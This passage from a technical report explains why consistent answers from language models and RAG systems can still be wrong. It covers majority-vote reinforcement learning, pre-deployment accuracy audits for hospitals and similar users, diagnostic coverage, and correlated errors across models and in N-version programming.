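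*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small models' accuracy on individual maths problems during training. Across two sets of problems, the models became less accurate on 21.6% of the problems they could initially solve, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average accuracy did not show these losses. Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although it got worse on 53.8% of the problems. Most of the improvement came from the model more reliably solving problems it already tended to get right.

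On the problems this model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues found that the model rarely returned to the right answer once a wrong one had taken over. They propose tracking how often the winning answer changes from one training step to the next. A sudden drop in that rate tends to come before accuracy falls, and it can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

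The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain why recovery is rare. If a share $v$ of the answers match the majority, the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{minority}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

If nine of ten answers are "daily", each of them gets +0.33 and the one "weekly" gets −3. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty for a dissenting answer grows without limit as the consensus strengthens. Con-RAG normalises its rewards in the same way. If three of its four answers to a wording were "daily" and earned the higher reward, the one "weekly" would get −1.73, however small the difference between the rewards.

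Chance can decide which answer a model settles on during majority-vote training. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this training on multiple-choice questions and found that the outcome depends on a short early competition between the leading answers. In one simulated case, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. None of the 1,792 answers that had reached a probability of 95% lost its lead with further training. A model that slightly favours "weekly" could therefore end up permanently answering "daily" because of a few unlucky samples.

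Drawing more samples reduces this kind of bad luck, but it doesn't help if the model's usual answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewards of this kind amplify a model's existing preferences. These rewards help when the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but in the paper's experiments every such method failed if training went on long enough.

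### Why wrong votes sometimes do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives the strongest argument on the other side. Each training step combines the changes suggested by many questions (256 in the main experiment), and a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The right votes push the model in a shared direction, while the wrong votes largely cancel out if they push it in unrelated directions.

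Their measurements support this. On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the update from correct answers. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where the untrained model's majority answer had been wrong. But rewards based on correct answers still worked better. They raised the share of MATH-500 problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while rewards based on votes raised it to 77.2%.

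This conflicts less with Lin and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, and Lin and colleagues found that a closely related model, Qwen3-4B, got worse on only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems. The two studies also differ in how often they repeat questions. TTRL trains repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when repeated questions let errors accumulate. Con-RAG goes through its training questions four times.

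Votes should also fail when many questions share an error. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the correct rewards. When they flipped about 20% of the rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed intact. When they flipped the same share using a single rule based on answer length, the update's alignment with the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29.

Errors in a RAG system could easily share a cause. One outdated guideline can cause wrong answers to every question about a drug, and a generator that always relies on the first passage will repeat that mistake across subjects. A larger batch of questions wouldn't cancel such errors. *JURY-RL* and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) address wrong votes with an outside check. The first uses formal proofs, and the second uses software tools. A methotrexate schedule has no formal proof, so a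 medical system would need a trusted reference or a clinician as its outside check.

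## How to use consistency metrics in high-stakes systems

Systems with the same consistency score can have very different error rates, so a hospital, law firm or bank has to check a sample of answers for accuracy before deployment to find out how often consistent answers are wrong in its own system. Once the system is in use, disagreement among answers is a good reason to hold an answer back, but no other check should be skipped because the answers agree.

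### What to measure before deployment

The sample should consist of questions that real users ask, in the form they ask them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show that an easier format can give misleading results. They tested 15 models, without retrieval, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. These scores use different scales, so they can't be compared directly. But the models ranked in nearly the same order on both, so a law firm could use multiple-choice questions to choose a model, but not to estimate how often it would mislead a lawyer.

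Experts need to write or approve the reference answers, which takes time. Reviewers on the Colombian project edited 93% of the questions at least once before approving them. A language model is a risky substitute for the experts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used strong models' answers as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because their wrong answers sometimes matched the strong model's mistakes and were counted as correct.

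Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 questions and runs each through its system in five wordings. All five answers agree on 700 questions, and 35 of those shared answers are wrong. On the other 300 questions the answers disagree, and the first answer, the one a user would have seen, is wrong 120 times. The hospital plans to release an answer only if all five agree. It should report five figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
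|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right first answers ÷ all questions | 845 ÷ 1,000 = 84.5% |
| Consistency | Questions with five agreeing answers ÷ all questions | 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70% |
| Accuracy among consistent answers | Right consistent answers ÷ consistent answers | 665 ÷ 700 = 95% |
| Consistent-error rate | Wrong consistent answers ÷ all questions | 35 ÷ 1,000 = 3.5% |
| Coverage | Questions answered without review ÷ all questions | 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70% |

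Consistency here is the share of questions with full agreement, which is a stricter measure than the share of agreeing pairs. It equals coverage only because the hospital releases an answer only when all five agree. If the hospital also released answers when four of the five agreed, coverage would rise and consistency would stay the same.

If a pharmacist reviews the 300 disagreements and corrects every error, she catches 120 of the 155 errors, or 77%. The error rate among answers that users see without review falls from 15.5% to 5%. Reviewing 300 questions at random would catch only about 46 errors, so disagreement helps locate errors. But 5% is far too high for drug doses, and 60% of the answers she reviews were already right.

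These results assume that the pharmacist and the software that compares answers make no mistakes. If she misses one error in ten, 47 wrong answers reach users instead of 35. The total is also 47 if she catches every error but the software treats one in ten disagreements as agreement, provided those disagreements contain a typical share of errors.

The hospital should also report accuracy separately for questions on which five, four or three answers agree, because stricter agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy. If it uses these results to choose its rule, it needs fresh questions to estimate how well the rule works, because the rule may have done well on the first sample by luck.

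### Why one combined score is not enough

Some evaluation tools combine quality and stability in a single number. Vectara's *Is Your RAG Consistent?*, a blog post from a company that sells RAG software, introduces one called the Consistency-Adjusted Index. The tool sends the same query to a system several times and scores each response on a metric such as *groundedness*, another name for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. If $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation,

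$$\text{CAI} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma}$$

In one of Vectara's examples, groundedness scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.16, for an index of 0.52. Three scores of 0.30 don't vary, but their index is only 0.30. It makes sense to rank the second set lower, since its answers are consistently poorly grounded. The index mostly measures average quality, because the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, which means the index is always at least two-thirds of the mean.

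A low consistency index doesn't show what went wrong. According to Vectara, a score of about 0.5 or less can indicate unstable quality, wide variation or consistent failure, and a hospital would need to respond to each differently.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered correctly | 80 | 70 |
| Questions answered correctly in two of four runs | 0 | 30 |
| Questions always given the same wrong answer | 20 | 0 |
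| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Average index | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers if only fully repeated answers are released | 20 of 100 | 0 of 70 |

A question answered correctly in two of four runs has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its index is 0.33. Both systems have an average index of 0.80 across all the questions. Checking for disagreement between runs catches every error in System B and none in System A, but it lowers System B's coverage. A hospital can't see that trade-off from the index.

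Vectara's tool also reports the mean and standard deviation, and it calculates the index separately for each metric. But the tool is designed to work without reference answers, so a system that answered the methotrexate question from the oncology document in every run could get a perfect index for groundedness. Vectara warns that similar answers can all be factually wrong. The index also measures only sampling consistency, because the query is the same in every run.

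### How many agreeing answers to check

Suppose the hospital improves its system and wants to claim that fewer than 1% of its consistent answers are wrong. An expert checks $n$ of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^n$. To make the claim with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

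The expert therefore has to check 299 consistent answers without finding an error. If 70% of questions get consistent answers, the hospital needs about 427 questions to get that many. Finding no errors would also put the consistent-error rate below 1%, since that rate is the same number of errors divided by a larger number of questions.

A plan that tolerates one error requires checking 473 answers. Lowering the target error rate to 0.1% requires checking 2,995 answers and finding no errors. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If 0.5% of its consistent answers are wrong, it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 checks without an error. The system in the first example, with an error rate of 5%, would have almost no chance of passing, and the expert would probably find a mistake within the first 14 answers.

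The calculation assumes that the 299 answers are independent, so five wordings of one question count as one answer. Questions that depend on the same leaflet aren't fully independent either, because one mistake in the leaflet can make all of their answers wrong. If the 299 questions drew on only 30 leaflets, the test would provide much weaker evidence than 299 independent answers would. The hospital should also test dosing questions separately, because easy questions about visiting hours could keep the overall error rate low.

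The expert should reach her own conclusion before she sees the system's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence her. If she notices only 80% of errors, 299 checks that find no errors support an error rate below 1.25% rather than below 1%.

This kind of testing becomes impractical when the acceptable error rate is very low. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checked answers. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. A hospital can realistically use a test to show that few answers are wrong, but it still needs to stop individual wrong answers from reaching patients.

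### What to do when answers disagree

A deployed system can answer several wordings of each question and compare the details someone might act on, such as the drug, dose and frequency. If any of these differ, it should withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. The system should retrieve documents separately for each wording, because sharing them raises agreement without making answers more accurate. Using five wordings takes about five times as much computation as using one, so an organisation may want to reserve this check for safety-critical questions.

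Withholding an answer helps only if there is a safe alternative. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two older systems that stopped when their programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could use backup procedures to fly and land safely. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results.

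A train can usually wait safely at a red signal, but a doctor treating a poisoned patient may not have time for a committee to settle the dose of an antidote. For urgent questions, the system could show her the relevant passages and connect her to an on-call pharmacist. The pharmacist should check the sources instead of just picking the answer that most wordings of the question produced, since the most common answer can be wrong.

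Too many referrals can make the review less effective. In the example, 180 of the 300 first answers were right, and a pharmacist who keeps seeing correct answers may start approving them without reading carefully. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems face a similar problem. Rausand writes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that the two main functions of such a system are to act when a dangerous deviation occurs and not to act when none has occurred.

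### Diagnostic coverage

Safety engineers have a measure for how many failures an automatic check detects. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls it *diagnostic coverage*. Rausand gives the formula as

$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_{D}}$$

where $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that the check detects and $\lambda_D$ the rate of all dangerous failures. (This is different from a question-answering system's coverage, the share of questions it answers.)

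The 77% in the hospital example counts all errors equally, while diagnostic coverage counts only the dangerous ones. Suppose only 50 of the 155 errors could injure someone, and the answers disagreed on 30 of those 50. Diagnostic coverage would then be 60%. A hospital should therefore record how harmful each error could be as well as whether an answer is wrong.

Diagnostic coverage also has a narrower purpose, since the standard's definition, quoted in Schneider Electric's glossary, refers to dangerous hardware failures. A worn-out sensor may fail at random while the one beside it still works. Consistent errors are more like what Rausand calls *systematic failures*, which have a definite cause and continue until someone changes the design, procedures or documentation. If an outdated leaflet makes a system give the wrong dose, someone has to replace the leaflet, because asking again doesn't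 help.

Rausand distinguishes two kinds of automatic test. A comparison test checks for differences between two units that should behave alike, much as a consistency check compares answers. A reference test checks one unit against known characteristics, such as the correct voltage. Two units with the same fault can pass a comparison test, so the standard treats shared causes of failure separately. In the guidance IEC (2010) published with the standard, one annex gives an example of calculating diagnostic coverage, and another explains how to estimate the effect of hardware failures with a common cause.

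### Checks for answers that agree

An organisation can add a review when answers disagree, but it shouldn't skip other checks to save money when they all agree. Comparing answers can't reveal an error when all of them agree on the same wrong answer. In the example, skipping the other checks would leave the 35 consistent errors unchecked.

Software can also check whether each source is current and authoritative before the generator sees it, by looking up its date, its publisher and whether a newer version has replaced it. In law, it can check whether a court has overruled a decision. This can catch an error that appears in the answers to every wording of a question because they all rely on the same outdated document. It doesn't detect when the generator misreads a current document, or when the retriever picks a good document about the wrong patients.

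Another check compares each claim in an answer with the passage it cites. This can catch invented facts and false citations, which are common when models answer from memory. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong norm or didn't exist. Software could catch the nonexistent ones by checking citations against an official database, but telling whether a real norm supports the claim requires reading it.

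The claim being checked has to include the circumstances it applies to. An oncology document supports the statement "take methotrexate daily", but not "take methotrexate daily for rheumatoid arthritis". The dangerous answer would pass a check that leaves out the disease. Even a careful check can't catch a false statement in the document, because the answer would match its source.

Expert audits can catch some of these remaining errors. An expert regularly draws a random sample of consistent answers and checks them against sources she trusts, regardless of what the system cited. She checks only a small share, so most errors still get through. But if she traces one error to a bad document, the hospital can correct every answer that depends on it.

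These audits resemble *proof tests* in engineering, which look for faults that automatic tests have missed. The chance of finding an error depends on how many answers the expert checks and how often those answers are wrong. An expert who checks 20 agreeing answers a day has a 64% chance of finding at least one error that day if 5% of such answers are wrong, and an 18% chance if 1% are wrong. A change of model, retriever, prompt or document collection can introduce new errors, so the hospital should repeat the full test after each major change.

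### Whether a second model would notice the error

A hospital could compare one model's answers with those of a model from another company, which might not make the same mistakes. Published figures on how often two models share an error seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found only a 9.6% overlap in consistent errors between two models, but Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

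The percentages measure different things. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong. Model B gets 30 of those questions wrong too, and 18 of its wrong answers match A's. Kim and colleagues would calculate the overlap as 18 out of 30, or 60%. But someone who uses B to check A needs to know what share of A's errors B would confirm, which is 18 out of 100, or 18%.

The figure from Tan and colleagues is closer to this second measure, but it covers only errors that the first model repeated in all 15 samples, and it counts a match only if the second model was just as consistent. A check that asked the second model once would probably confirm more errors, because it would also include mistakes the second model makes only some of the time.

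The kinds of question differ too. The 60% is an average over pairs drawn from 71 models, which answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two wrong answers chosen at random would match 33% of the time. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Tan and colleagues used open questions, where wrong answers can differ in more ways.

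Two models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

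Neither study used retrieval. In a RAG system, the overlap could be much higher if both models read the same documents. A second model is a better check if it searches a different collection of documents with its own retriever.

The table shows how much this matters for the hospital's 700 consistent answers if the second model matches 85% of the 665 right answers and the hospital reviews every answer on which the models differ.

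| Share of the 35 errors that the second model repeats | Wrong answers released | All answers released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second model | 35 | 700 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 7 | 572 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 21 | 586 | 3.6% |
| 100% | 35 | 600 | 5.8% |

If the second model repeats every error, the check removes only right answers, and the error rate among the released answers goes up.

Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the first model's answer, and used a probe to look for signs of error in the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Across four models and two datasets, the gains were 0.01 to 0.08 when they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

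In a smaller comparison, a large reader from a different model family worked best. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires labelled examples and access to the models' activations, which commercial APIs may not expose.

### When four models agree

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested agreement among four recent models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model independently solved the same problems once. On the competition problems in MATH-500, all four agreed on 85% of the questions, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Accepting answers on which at least three models agreed raised coverage to 94% of the questions and lowered accuracy to 98.5%.

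Agreement was much less reliable on other subjects. Unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA's graduate science questions and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The four models gave the same wrong answer to 3.0% of all questions in GPQA and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro. Liu calls this rate the *shared-error floor*, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors.

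The GPQA result may be too pessimistic. The grading software marked only six unanimous answers wrong, and Liu found that two of them were correct. Correcting these raises the accuracy of unanimous answers to about 85%. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only 36.9%, below the 48% that the older GPT-4.1 reached in Ding's tests, so the grading may have rejected other correct answers too.

The four real errors came from shared assumptions. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. Hospital experts could make a similar mistake about units, but they could also recognise it in an audit.

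Liu also gives a formula for predicting the shared-error floor. Let $a$ be the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. For two models, the formula simplifies to

$$F = s^2 (1-a)\left[(1-a)(1-\rho) + \rho\right]$$

If two models are each 90% accurate, with $s = 0.6$ and no correlation, they would agree on a wrong answer to 0.36% of questions. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 1.98%, more than five times as high. The average correlation among Liu's models from different companies was 0.47, so anyone who assumes independence could badly underestimate the risk. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the full formula gives about 0.39%, so extra models can still help.

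The simple formula predicted a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro, but the measured floor was 14%. A version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted 15.5%. Both versions need labelled answers, and Liu suggests that a few hundred from the relevant domain are enough.

A panel of models doesn't replace repeated answers from one model. On one set of 30 competition problems, the panel chose right answers more often, but agreement among one model's repeated answers better distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. Thirty problems are too few to settle the matter, but the result gives a hospital some reason to keep testing paraphrases after adding a second model.

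### Programs that failed together

Engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, people working separately write several programs from the same specification, and software compares the outputs. Some advocates proposed testing safety-critical programs without an answer key by assuming an output was correct whenever two programs agreed.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

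The programs were very reliable, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. Some programmers made the same mistake. For example, more than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees.

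Comparing two programs would still have exposed most failures. When one program failed, another chosen at random also failed only about 2% of the time, as calculated from the paper's tables. Some pairs were far worse. Program 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323 tests that program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed. On those tests, comparing the two could have revealed a failure only when their wrong outputs differed.

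Knight and Leveson argued only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and that their result might not apply to other programs. Some of the method's proponents disputed the study. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. Butler and Finelli also doubted the independence assumption, and argued that experiments could not justify it at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

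In safety engineering, according to Rausand, one layer of protection counts as independent of another only if someone can demonstrate that the two have no potential for a common cause of failure. Two language models trained on much of the same public text and given the same retrieved documents would not meet that standard.

A hospital can still measure how much a particular second model helps. It can give that model the questions that produced the first model's known consistent errors, along with the documents it would have in normal use, and count how many of the errors it repeats. If the second model repeated none of the 35 errors in the example, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would repeat fewer than about 8% of such errors, because the sample is so small.
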